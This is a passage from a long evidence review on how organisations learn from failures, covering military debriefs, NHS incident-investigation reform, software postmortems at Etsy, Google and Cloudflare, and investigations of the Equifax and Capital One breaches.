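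Most debriefs focus on what went wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested this practice with Israeli soldiers doing navigation exercises. After each day of training, one group reviewed only its failures, and the other reviewed its successes too. The second group improved more. At the start, soldiers in both groups had a richer understanding of their failed exercises than of their successful ones, presumably because people seldom ask why something worked.

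This was a field experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The soldiers who discussed both kinds of event may also have benefited from having more to discuss. Navigation suits debriefing unusually well because a soldier who takes a wrong turn finds out the same day, while a maintenance team may not learn for years that it tightened a bolt badly.

### Better performance and fewer accidents

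Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from real work, and the rest came from simulations. The average effect in real work was 0.56, so the benefit seems to extend beyond simulations. But better performance does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because a team can use its new skill to work faster instead of more safely. Rasmussen's model of work drifting towards the accident boundary would predict this. Serious accidents also often depend on decisions about design, staffing or maintenance that a team cannot change in an 18-minute debrief.

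Accidents are also much harder to study because they are rare. Researchers need about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.67 standard deviations by the usual statistical standard. They would need to follow about 470,000 jobs in each group to have the same chance of detecting that debriefs halve a serious accident rate of 1 in 10,000 jobs. Hardly any team, and few companies, could supply that many comparable jobs, so researchers measure outcomes that need smaller samples.

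Some of the best evidence about actual harm comes from surgery, where deaths are common enough to count. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 American veterans' hospitals during a programme that taught surgical teams to communicate better and hold checklist-guided briefings and debriefings. Deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet completed it. The order in which hospitals received the training was not random, and it is unknown how much of the difference came from the debriefings. Even so, these results are better evidence of a benefit to patients than simulator scores are.

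Serou and colleagues looked for methods that hospitals could borrow from high-reliability organisations. They found 5,921 articles and kept 25, of which 15 were original studies. The methods fell into four groups: debriefs, simulations in which staff repeat the tasks involved in an incident, training in communication and decision-making, and reporting systems that spread safety messages. One simulation, run after an airliner crashed in Canada with ice and snow on its wings, helped flight crews recognise how fatigue and stress limit performance.

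Serou and colleagues could not combine the eight purely quantitative studies because their designs and outcomes differed too much. They concluded that all four kinds of tool were promising and did not recommend one over the others. Their review adds less support than its 25 articles might suggest, because these include both Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis and Ellis and Davidi's experiment. Some of the other articles concern how people feel about a method. A firefighter quoted in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* valued the chance "to say something without retribution". This is a good reason to hold debriefs, but it does not show whether they reduce injuries among firefighters.

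### Organisations with failures behind them

Other researchers use the accident records of whole industries, which give them enough cases to compare. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that variety makes people look beyond simple explanations such as pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines, which serve a narrow part of the market. Generalist airlines gained more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

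In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They estimated how each organisation's past successes and failures affected the outcome of later launches. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

The results fit the idea that investigating failures helps, but neither study compared organisations that reviewed their failures with those that did not. After a rocket explodes, its builder may get more money, change suppliers, redesign an engine or delay the next launch. It will almost certainly hold an inquiry too, and we cannot tell from launch records which of these led to any later improvement. Organisations that fail too often may also leave the industry, which would make those with long records atypical.

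Chance can also look like learning. Suppose 100 rockets each have a fixed 10% risk of failing. About ten will fail on their first launch, and about nine of those ten will succeed on their second, even though nobody has learned anything. Statistical models can allow for some of these problems, but they cannot provide a comparison group that had the same failures and skipped the inquiry. In the airline study, someone also had to decide what caused each incident, so a varied list of causes may partly reflect a thorough investigator.

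### Where lessons get lost

If reviews have less effect than they could, it may be because few lessons make it through the whole learning cycle. *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014) used a survey and case studies to identify where lessons are lost. The main bottlenecks were in planning the response and evaluating it, so many organisations made little effective use of what their investigators had found.

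ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety specialists, lists symptoms that managers can look for in their own organisations. Several of the cases described earlier fit them:

| Stage | How the lesson gets lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report too little, or reports lack detail | Mechanics who heard nothing back had little reason to report again |
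| Analysis | Investigators stop at the direct cause | A Hong Kong hospital blamed unclear communication for a wrong dose without saying what was unclear |
| Planning and action | Managers do not follow up recommendations | The warning about reactor cooling stalled at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island |
| Evaluation | Nobody checks whether the change works | A hospital's new lens protocol did not stop a second wrong lens a year later |
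| Sharing | Organisations do not learn from each other | United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA |

Organisations can also lose lessons after acting on them, especially if the lessons exist only as training or advice. ESReDA quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on". This is too strong for lessons built into equipment, since a narrow vessel or a one-way valve keeps working after its designer has retired.

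The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Broken trust* gives a recent example of the failure to share lessons. Bill Kirkup led inquiries into maternity care at two English hospital trusts, Morecambe Bay and, seven years later, East Kent, and acknowledged that his findings at the second were disappointingly familiar from the first.

Drupsteen-Sint also held seven group interviews in industrial and construction companies to find out why lessons get lost. The participants cited lack of time, fear of the consequences, unhelpful beliefs, lack of knowledge and no sense of urgency. She argues that fixing one step, for instance with a better form for action plans, improves only that step, while addressing these deeper causes helps the entire process. This is plausible, but the interviews recorded what people believed about their own companies. Drupsteen-Sint also belonged to the group that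 wrote the ESReDA guide, so the guide's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. She leaves the long-term effects of a better learning process to future research.

### Studying work that goes well

A company could carry out every step well and still draw the wrong conclusions, because incidents are a biased sample of its work. Perrow made this complaint about accident investigations. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 medication errors and finds that someone had interrupted the nurse in 80 of them. If nurses are also interrupted on 80% of the rounds that go well, interruptions do not help explain the errors, but if that figure is 20%, they are a strong warning sign. The hospital cannot get that figure from its incident reports, however carefully it investigates the incidents.

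Hollnagel calls the traditional approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and investigators explain the ones that do. He proposes adding Safety-II, in which safety means that as many things as possible go right. As in his FRAM method, he assumes that success and failure both come from the way people adjust to conditions. He therefore wants organisations to use observation and interviews, as airlines do on ordinary flights, to learn how everyday work succeeds.

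Leveson replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a caricature of safety engineering, because engineers in aviation and defence have for decades analysed hazards and designed them out before accidents happened. She is also wary of front-line judgement, and argues that if operators constantly have to adapt to keep a system safe, it is often better to redesign the system so that they do not have to.

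Leveson is right about aircraft design, but her objection applies less well to hospitals, where patient safety has depended heavily on reporting and investigating harm. A different problem with learning from success is that work can go well and still be dangerous, as when shuttle flights before Challenger returned with damaged seals. Observers therefore need to understand the hazard as well as the work. There is much less evidence for the larger claim that adopting Safety-II reduces accidents than there is for debriefs.

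### England changes its method

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) previously had to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness, usually with root cause analysis. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of that period, reports that progress in reducing harm was limited worldwide and that the NHS faced similar criticism. The NHS introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023 for all NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*).

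NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* replaces the threshold with a proportionate response. A trust can investigate fewer incidents in more depth and hold debriefs for others. Investigators are supposed to involve patients and families and to examine the whole system of work, including tasks, equipment, surroundings and organisation.

In *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the NHS, reported that staff like the change but that skill and support are in short supply. Of 21,952 people who had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course, 6,598 had completed it, and most had no expert to guide them afterwards. Many investigators had learned the vocabulary of systems but sorted their findings into separate categories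 without asking how they affected each other. Some still collected written statements because they had no time for interviews.

The report is based on interviews with HSSIB's own trainers and investigators, who meet hundreds of NHS staff but probably hear most from those who want help. The Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026) found similar support in a trial of the framework in general practice. It used 36 survey responses, plus interviews and focus groups with 30 people at the pilot sites, who were also probably more interested than the average family doctor.

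Better evidence comes from investigators' reports. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one large mental health trust. The researchers scored each report on eight questions, from 0 for little evidence of good practice to 2 for good evidence. The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73. All seven new reports received full marks for involving the people affected and for taking a systems approach. Smaller improvements, such as in treating human error as a symptom of a wider problem, could have been due to chance.

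The recommendations changed much less. Challinor and colleagues sorted them by strength. The strongest kind removes a hazard, the next builds in a safeguard, and the weakest, called administrative, relies on people to behave differently. They found:

| | Root cause analysis | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in seven reports | 57 | 136 |
| Remove or replace the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
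| Build in a safeguard | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Administrative | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

The most common recommendation under both systems was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. One recommendation in a new report was that "professionals should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", which doesn't specify any action. The percentages make the new framework look slightly worse than it should, because its reports contained 15 stronger recommendations, compared with 10 before. But they also contained 121 weak ones, and a trust with 136 recommendations to carry out may struggle to give the 15 stronger ones enough attention.

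The study was small, and the two sets of reports covered different events. All seven new investigations concerned deaths or homicides, while the old ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. The scoring questions came from the new framework, which put the old reports at a disadvantage. These problems make the rise in quality less impressive than it looks. They affect the finding about weak recommendations less, because it used a general ranking of safety measures that engineers apply in many industries.

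Changing the investigation method evidently did not change what the trust could or would do about the findings. This is consistent with the bottleneck that Drupsteen-Sint found at the planning stage. It may also be because, in mental health care, it is easier to remove a fixture that a patient could use for self-harm than to design a safeguard against a mistaken judgement about risk.

None of these evaluations measured whether patients were harmed less. Nottingham University Business School's *The Response Study*, a national evaluation planned to run from May 2022 to August 2025, was meant to examine both the framework's introduction and its impact, but has apparently not yet published results on harm. It will be difficult to attribute any improvement to the framework, because every trust had to adopt it from the same autumn and no similar trusts kept the old system.

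## How do software teams review outages?

Software companies used to ship their products in boxes and leave customers to run them. Many now run the software on their own servers, so an outage costs them money immediately. J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, argues in ACM Queue that this made them take a new interest in the postmortem, the incident review that software organisations customarily write.

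### Blameless postmortems

In a 2012 post, John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, described the blameless postmortem, a way of reviewing outages that drew on Dekker, Hollnagel and other safety researchers. Engineers who contributed to an outage describe what they did, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed, and they are not punished for what they say. Allspaw later republished the post on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

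Allspaw makes the usual argument for a just culture, that people who expect a reprimand leave out details others need. He supports it with reasoning rather than outage figures. He says engineers are still accountable under this approach, because they have to help design the remedy and teach their colleagues about the mistake.

Google adopted blameless postmortems in site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping large services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem of the month, reading clubs, and an exercise in which new engineers re-enact an old outage. In 2014 an engineer told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues awarded him two bonuses for reversing the release immediately. Google says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures.

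### The STELLA report

Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX formed a consortium called SNAFUcatchers with safety researchers at Ohio State University. About 20 people from the group met in New York in March 2017, and each company presented an incident for the others to question. The group's report, *Winter storm STELLA*, observes that engineers never see running software directly. They look at screens and infer the rest from their own mental model of how the system works, which goes out of date as colleagues change the system.

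In one incident, engineers wanted to install a new version of the web server program Apache on a single test machine. They changed an installation script without realising that several hundred other servers would pick up the change. The new version failed to start, and the servers dropped out of service in batches. The site stayed online because automatic updating happened to be broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

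In another incident, a company had installed a program that recorded every command its engineers typed, partly to provide timelines for postmortems. When the logging system jammed, the recorder made even simple commands hang while the engineers were trying to find the fault.

On this view, the main product of a postmortem is a better mental model of the system. One participant said that postmortems repeatedly reveal that the system works in ways people had not known about. The participants all agreed that postmortems improve their technology and organisations, but this is weak evidence because they already ran postmortems and had chosen which incidents to present.

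### From trigger to closed remediation item

Etsy (2016) published an account, based on real meeting notes, of how a team reviewed a nine-minute outage. Combined with Google's guidance and the practices of the SNAFUcatchers companies, it shows how a thorough postmortem can proceed:

1. An event meets a threshold that the team set in advance, such as any loss of data or an outage that users notice. Google (2023) also recommends a postmortem for a near miss that would have met the threshold without luck.
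2. One or two people prepare. They collect logs and chat messages, interview the main participants and draft a timeline.
3. The group meets, usually for about an hour. The Etsy engineer, whom the account calls Phil, began by apologising for not paying attention. The facilitator asked him to go back to the moments before the release and show what he had looked at. Two colleagues had approved his change, and he had waited for the automated tests and read that zero had failed. When he put the page on the big screen, a colleague said that it showed eight failures. In a small italic font with slashed zeros, the two digits looked almost the same.
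4. The group agrees on remediation items. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, advise Google's teams and others to start each item with a verb, limit its scope and make clear when it is finished. "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" fails this test, while adding an alert whenever more than 1% of requests produce errors passes it.
5. Senior engineers check the draft, and its author shares it widely. Every item gets an owner and one of four priority levels. At Google, any outage that users noticed must produce at least one item in the top two levels.
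6. The team tracks the items until someone closes them. Lunney and colleagues report that lack of follow-up is the most common failing in Google's postmortems. Google's teams closed high-priority items faster on average, but among items still open, those at the second-highest level were almost as old as those at the lowest.

Phil's colleagues had been ready to write "engineer error" on the incident report and return to work. A review that only filled in the form would probably have differed from the interview like this:

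| | Filling in the form | Interviewing the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineer error | Phil read an 8 as a 0 |
| Evidence | The times, the code change and Phil's apology | The page he used, and what his colleagues saw on it |
| Likely remediation item | Remind engineers to check the test results | Change the font |
| Question left open | Why Phil thought the tests had passed | Why anyone could release code that had failed its tests |

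The facilitator also asked who else in the room had seen a zero, a quick test of whether Phil had been unusually careless. Most people raised their hands. But changing the font is a fairly weak remedy, because the next engineer still has to read the number. Software that blocked the release after a failed test would be stronger, and Lunney and colleagues generally recommend automated fixes.

Forms are still useful because they are quick and make incidents easier to compare. Etsy wants reviewers to combine the facts from a form with the accounts of several people. In another Etsy review, the facilitator asked each engineer to draw the system as they pictured it. Together, the drawings were more complete than any one of them, and colleagues could correct each other's misunderstandings.

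### Reed's criticism of the fix list

Reed thinks most companies hold postmortems mainly to produce fixes. He cites an industry survey in which 91% of respondents said the core purpose was to collect and record remediation items. In the typical meeting he describes, someone asks how to make "100 percent" sure the incident never happens again, and people nod at expensive ideas they would normally laugh at. He calls the resulting lists static because they address one incident in a system that keeps changing.

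The most common postmortem template in his research is used to record the incident. The record can prove that the organisation did something, but not that the action worked. Other templates list questions for the facilitator or refer readers to more detailed records.

Reed also watched 12 engineers from three teams at one company for three months. In one incident, a security engineer disabled some options in a shared software library. Days later, another team released an update that used the library and caused an outage. The postmortem showed that the security team did not know which versions of the library other teams were using. The security team then began to track those versions and to ask teams with old ones what was stopping them from upgrading. A list of fixes for that one outage might not have included these steps.

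Teams at the company usually identified their remediation items before the meeting, and could reorder or drop them. A team might accept occasional short outages if it had more important work. Reed's argument implies that items should change as people understand the system better, though he gives no procedure for revising them. Lunney and colleagues partly agree. They tell teams to reword poor items and close obsolete ones, but warn that leaving an item undone means accepting that the same outage may happen again.

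Reed chose a company that was already performing well, and he did not measure whether its approach reduced outages. Letting teams drop items is also risky, because a team under pressure to release new features may drop the inconvenient ones while its customers suffer the consequences. It would be safer to require a written reason and the agreement of someone whose service depends on the team's work.

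### Engineers at a space research centre

The company Reed studied kept postmortems, and its engineers used them. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) found much weaker habits in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports about 15 space missions. They chose it because they expected it to be good at learning from failure.

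The lead author interviewed ten engineers there, whose experience ranged from under five years to more than 20. The researchers also used five earlier pilot interviews from the defence, healthcare, manufacturing and car industries. The median interview lasted 53 minutes. Two analysts developed codes from five of the transcripts, then each coded another independently and agreed on 92% of it. Unlike kappa, this percentage is not corrected for agreement by chance. The analysts then divided the remaining transcripts between them and grouped the codes into themes.

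None of the ten engineers described a formal process for gathering lessons. Whether anyone reflected on a failure depended on how serious it was and on who cared enough to do it. Some engineers did not distinguish learning a lesson from fixing a bug. One said the lesson from an issue would be to fix it, which is single-loop learning in Argyris's sense.

Half of the engineers said that nobody recorded lessons. When someone did, the notes could end up in the bug tracker, a wiki, meeting minutes or a scientific paper, and colleagues often did not know where to look. Only the most experienced engineer mentioned questionnaires for reviewing failures, and he admitted that people did not always use them.

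They mostly shared lessons by talking, in short daily meetings or over coffee. All of them named that same senior engineer as the person to ask about a problem. Asking an expert is quick and works well until that person is away or leaves. Six of the ten described losing knowledge when staff left. One, who had joined just before her senior colleague left, said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds".

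Every engineer had seen the same kinds of failure recur. The senior engineer recalled a distressed project manager calling him because a satellite would not start. The engineer already knew the fault, which someone had fixed three months earlier. The call led to a new test process and a research project, but the engineers described such improvements as exceptions.

The main obstacle to reviews was a lack of time. The engineers also did research and managed projects, and their funding covered the project but not a review afterwards. One predicted that "everyone will hate you" if you propose another meeting for reflection. Others thought that reviews would save time overall, because repeated mistakes were already taking up so much of it. Several said that the centre's hardware teams learned from failures more carefully because hardware mistakes cost more to fix. But a colleague pointed out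 that getting approval for a software update on the space station can take six months to a year.

The lead author of the study was an intern at the centre, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors who had also suggested whom to interview. Such ties would normally make findings more flattering, so they probably do not explain this study's unflattering findings. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had no comparison with a similar department that held regular postmortems. They can show that lessons got lost and failures recurred, but not how many failures a better process would have prevented. They also treated the centre as a high-reliability organisation because of the work it does, without examining its safety record.

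### Why repair times say little about learning

Many companies judge their response to outages by mean time to repair (MTTR), the total repair time divided by the number of incidents. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software incidents, provides evidence against this measure. Its 2021 report covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that companies resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, while a few took far longer. A few long outages can therefore determine the average.

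The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident Log* for its cloud platform shows how unstable MTTR can be. The average was 35 hours 36 minutes in the last quarter of 2023 and 1 hour 39 minutes in the third quarter of 2024. The log lists one incident for the 2023 quarter and two for the 2024 quarter, so the difference shows almost nothing about whether the team had improved. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, used real data and simulations to show that even with more incidents, companies cannot reliably detect improvements from such averages.

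MTTR can even get worse because a team has learned. Suppose a team has nine one-hour outages and one 11-hour outage in a year, so its MTTR is two hours. It studies the short outages and prevents eight like them the following year. That leaves one outage of one hour and one of 11 hours, so MTTR triples to six hours, although total downtime has fallen from 20 hours to 12.

A long outage is not necessarily a serious one either. *The 2022 VOID Report* (The VOID, 2022) used a database expanded to nearly 10,000 reports, added a measure of severity, and found no correlation between severity and duration.

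The VOID's researchers recommend tracking whether a service meets targets that matter to its users, and how many people and teams work on each incident. Both are more informative than MTTR, but neither measures what people learned. That requires asking them, or checking whether they handle the next surprise differently. The database is also biased because companies choose which incidents to publish, and it contains few near misses.

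### A public account of a large outage

SNAFUcatchers call public incident reports "pale and stale" compared with what the people involved know. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, publishes unusually detailed reports. On 18 November 2025, many of those websites showed errors for about three hours, and the company published its report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the same day under its chief executive's name.

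According to the report, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made a routine query return duplicate entries. This doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. The file went out to servers across the network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it.

The report also explains why it was reasonable for the responders to suspect an attack at first, although they spent time on the wrong explanation as a result. The errors came and went because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and at first only some versions were faulty. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to fail at about the same time.

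The report covers the decisions made before the outage in much less detail. It acknowledges an old assumption about what the query would return, but does not say whether anyone reconsidered it when approving the new permissions. It also does not explain why the programmers let the software crash at the limit instead of continuing with the previous file. The remediation items are all technical, with no owners or dates. An internal version may contain these details, and a company has legal and commercial reasons not to publish them, but engineers elsewhere then cannot learn from them.

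On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. The fault was different, but again a change had spread across the network too quickly for anyone to catch the problem. The company said its work to make such changes safer was not yet finished. The known weakness had remained for 17 days after the first outage, despite a good report, but that is a short time for work of that size, so the second outage does not prove that the first review failed.

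### Does blamelessness protect managers?

A common worry is that blameless postmortems hide poor management, and evidence from SNAFUcatchers gives this some support. Postmortems at the companies they studied concentrated on code and architecture, and rarely considered staffing, deadlines or how managers had divided resources. After expensive incidents, some became "stage plays" that confirmed what managers had already decided. If a manager has cut the testing team and the review discusses only the failed test, it protects both the manager and the engineer from blame.

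Defenders of blameless reviews can reply that blaming individuals usually protects managers even better. SNAFUcatchers point out that calling an incident human error blames one person and clears the rest of the organisation. They also distinguish blame, which attributes an outcome to a source, from a sanction, or penalty. Many reviews that companies call blameless are free of sanctions rather than blame. Such a review can conclude that understaffing contributed to an outage, and name the decision that caused the understaffing, without punishing whoever made that decision.

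This answers the objection in principle, but somebody still has to bring up staffing in the meeting. The facilitator is normally an employee, and Courtney Nash, who leads research at the VOID, told InfoQ that senior managers who want a culprit can undermine a blameless review. In aviation, an independent authority runs the most serious investigations. A software company that keeps its postmortems in-house could at least choose a facilitator who does not report to the managers whose decisions are in question.

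## What changes when the incident is an attack?

When Cloudflare's network began to fail in November 2025, its engineers first suspected an attack. If they had been right, repairing the software might not have been enough, because an attacker can respond to the repair. Raised edges on warehouse shelves will reduce the number of falling boxes, but a thief who finds the back door locked may try the loading bay.

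### What an opponent changes

Attacks and accidents still have a lot in common. Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from safety science*, note that successful cyberattacks often combine deliberate acts with ordinary lapses, such as an employee failing to follow a security policy. Investigators can study these lapses with the methods they use for accidents.

A deliberate attack can be more likely than a random fault to get past the same defences. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with three defences each, and each defence is down 10% of the time, independently of the others. A fault that strikes one server at random will get past all three defences one time in 1,000. But an attacker can search for a server with all three defences down, and at any given moment there is a 63% chance that at least one exists.

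Madnick (2022), in *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story*, replies that defenders often have the advantage, because an attacker must complete a series of steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to intervene. But defenders only have this advantage if someone is watching for those steps. At Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, the system that should have flagged suspicious traffic had not worked for at least nine months when intruders stole data on 148 million people in 2017. The company discovered the attack when it repaired the system.

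Investigators also have to doubt their evidence. Engineers build flight recorders to survive a crash, but an intruder may delete or alter the logs. Madnick imagines bank robbers who use the security cameras' default password to switch them off and erase the video. Investigators should compare logs with copies the intruder could not reach, and should not treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

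Secrecy makes it harder to learn from an attack. Microsoft reported in 2022 that members of Lapsus$, a hacking group that included teenagers, had joined their victims' crisis calls to find out how the victims planned to respond. An attacker could find a debrief held on a compromised network equally useful. Victims also have reason to keep quiet because customers may sue them and regulators may fine them. Hacked companies usually have no legal protection comparable to that covering aviation safety investigations.

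### Choosing an accident model

Ebert and colleagues reviewed the accident models of safety science and proposed a way to choose among them after a cyberattack, based on the purpose of the inquiry, the skills and time available, and how much of the organisation it should cover. An investigator who needs a quick repair can use a simple model, but finding out why the same thing keeps happening requires a model that includes management, and probably also requires colleagues who can interview people as well as read logs.

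They recommend starting with the simplest model and moving to a more complex one only if the simple one does not explain enough. A missing software update may fully explain why one machine was vulnerable. If malware has infected a single computer, it may be enough to trace the events back to an email attachment. Serious or recurring incidents justify more work. If attackers repeatedly trick staff with fake messages (phishing), investigators might examine the organisation's security culture.

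The 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, offers a test. An intruder obtained the personal information of 106 million people, and the best-known explanation was a wrongly configured firewall. Sorting the published findings by the types of model that Ebert and colleagues describe gives five different explanations:

| Type of model | Explanation of the breach | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
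| Single-factor | Someone configured a firewall wrongly | Correct the configuration |
| Linear, such as Swiss cheese | Several defences failed, including the controls against data loss | Repair the defences or add more |
| Cultural or management | Internal audit missed weaknesses, and the board was too lenient with managers | Strengthen audit and oversight |
| Control, such as STAMP | The board did not hear directly from the head of information security | Create a direct reporting line |
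| Resilience, such as FRAM | The bank was poorly prepared to notice an intruder and limit the damage | Practise detection and recovery |

### Who was responsible at Capital One?

Much of the organisational evidence comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the OCC traced the problem to 2015, when Capital One moved its computing to a cloud service without establishing effective risk management. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), the OCC also found that internal auditors had failed to identify weaknesses in the cloud systems and report them to the board's audit committee. The auditors did raise some concerns, but the board "failed to take effective actions to hold management accountable", according to the order quoted by SecureWorld.

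*A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023) applies Cybersafety, which adapts Leveson's STAMP model and its CAST procedure to cyberattacks. Khan and colleagues worked from public documents and drew a control structure from federal agencies down to the firewall. They found failures at every level, according to *Understanding cybersecurity at multiple levels* (2025), a summary by the security software company Doppler.

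One of these concerned the board, which had no direct channel to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting the bank's data. Khan and colleagues argue that this left the board with a poor picture of the risk, or in CAST's terms a flawed process model, and led it to give ineffective direction. Lower down, one team built and ran the systems and another was responsible for their security. Either the security team's warnings did not reach the builders or the builders did not act on them. The public record was apparently not enough to determine which, although interviews with a few people from each team might have been.

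The analysis explains more about the incident than the firewall does, but the OCC had already found serious failures of audit and oversight without using CAST. CAST adds a possible reason for the board's inaction. This reason is incomplete because the OCC says the board received some of the auditors' concerns and still did not hold managers to account. A direct line to the CISO would help the board learn about risks it had not heard of, but it might not change how the board responded to the risks it already knew about.

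Khan and colleagues also observe that most companies with a major breach had no CISO at executive level. Perrow's complaint about accident investigators applies here, because the lack of an executive-level CISO explains very little if most companies without a breach also lack one.

The choice of model passes the test in one respect. A breach of this size calls for a systemic model, and using one led investigators to ask questions they would not have asked if they had only repaired the firewall. However, the bank's weaknesses dated from 2015. If an intruder had exploited them in 2016 and seen only ten records, an investigator following the same rule could have corrected the firewall and stopped. Ebert and colleagues let the damage determine the depth of the inquiry, although a near miss can reveal the same weaknesses with much less harm. They also acknowledge that safety science offers no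 clear guidance on choosing a model and that nobody yet knows how much any of these models improves security.

Equifax said that criminals had exploited a weakness in a website, a true explanation that is easy to mistake for a complete one. In *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story*, Madnick asks why the monitoring system had failed. Its security certificates had expired, and staff had to track hundreds or thousands of them by hand. Someone had proposed automating this, but the managers of the various applications did not see it as a priority. Kabanov and Madnick (2021), in *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, identified 19 systemic failures across four levels of the company.

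Madnick calls choices like the one about certificates "semiconscious" because managers make them without considering the danger. He says every major attack his group studied resulted from such choices. This claim is hard to assess because managers also turn down sensible proposals at companies that never suffer a breach.

### What companies do after an attack

Few companies get an outside analysis like these, so most learning depends on their own reviews. *Learning from cyber security incidents* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2023) reviews 30 academic studies of how organisations learn from attacks, selected from 3,986 articles. The studies reported that too few people took part in reviews, investigations of causes were superficial and organisations made little effort to see that lessons were carried out. None of the studies found an organisation that evaluated whether its changes had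 reduced later incidents.

For *I don't think we're there yet* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2024), the same researchers then interviewed 34 security practitioners between October 2022 and April 2023. All worked for organisations with UK operations and more than 250 employees, from banks to transport companies. They had spent an average of 15 years in the field, and half were CISOs or leaders who reported directly to one. The interviews lasted 39 minutes on average, compared with two hours for a critical decision interview, and covered each organisation's general practice instead of reconstructing one attack.

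None of the organisations had deliberately assessed how well it learned. Many practitioners pointed out that the same incident had not happened again, but this is even weaker evidence of learning in security than in safety, because the attackers may have moved on to another company or found a different way in.

Reviews often stopped at the control that had failed. One practitioner said that a large number of unpatched machines was a reason to examine the whole process rather than "thrash the patching people harder", but that nobody had time to do so. Others said their teams were exhausted after a serious attack and moved on as soon as normal work resumed. A 2005 study cited in the paper calls this a capability trap, because teams that spend all their time handling incidents have none left for preventing them.

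The depth of a review also depended on how someone had classified the incident, usually with the immediate response in mind. One practitioner described incidents that start at the second-highest priority, drop to the third when they turn out to be less serious, and so never get a review. Organisations sometimes departed from their own definitions for political reasons. Some near misses probably go unreviewed this way, although they are often the incidents people could discuss most freely.

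Organisations varied more in how they tracked remediation items. In banking and other regulated industries, senior risk committees followed each item to completion. Elsewhere, the response team's job often ended with its report, and each department had to manage its own items. One organisation kept a central list and chased people manually, which a practitioner called "non-automated nagware". Organisations tracked quick repairs better than broad improvements, and few tested whether a change had worked.

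Several practitioners valued incidents as a chance to get funding. One said, "Never let a good incident go to waste". The money can pay for protection that managers had refused for years, but the security team can also use the incident to recommend whatever it already wanted. Another practitioner observed that a person who came from patch management will think that patching matters most.

Patterson and colleagues use Argyris's theory to suggest that executives accept reports without much scrutiny because hard questions might unsettle their teams or expose the executives' own part in the causes. This is plausible, but they interviewed security staff, not executives, who might have given a different account. The evidence on tracking and time is stronger, because practitioners had little to gain by describing their own process as weak. Patterson and colleagues also found more mature practices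 than earlier researchers had, so the older studies may be too gloomy.

### What lawyers keep out of the report

More than half of the practitioners said fear of legal or regulatory consequences significantly affected how deeply their organisations investigated and what they did next. One said litigation had had "the most chilling effect on enabling people to learn lessons". Another described nervousness about writing down root causes at all.

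*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines the reasons, using more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication for legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a breach, a company therefore often has its lawyers hire the forensic firm, so that they can argue that the firm's findings are part of their legal work.

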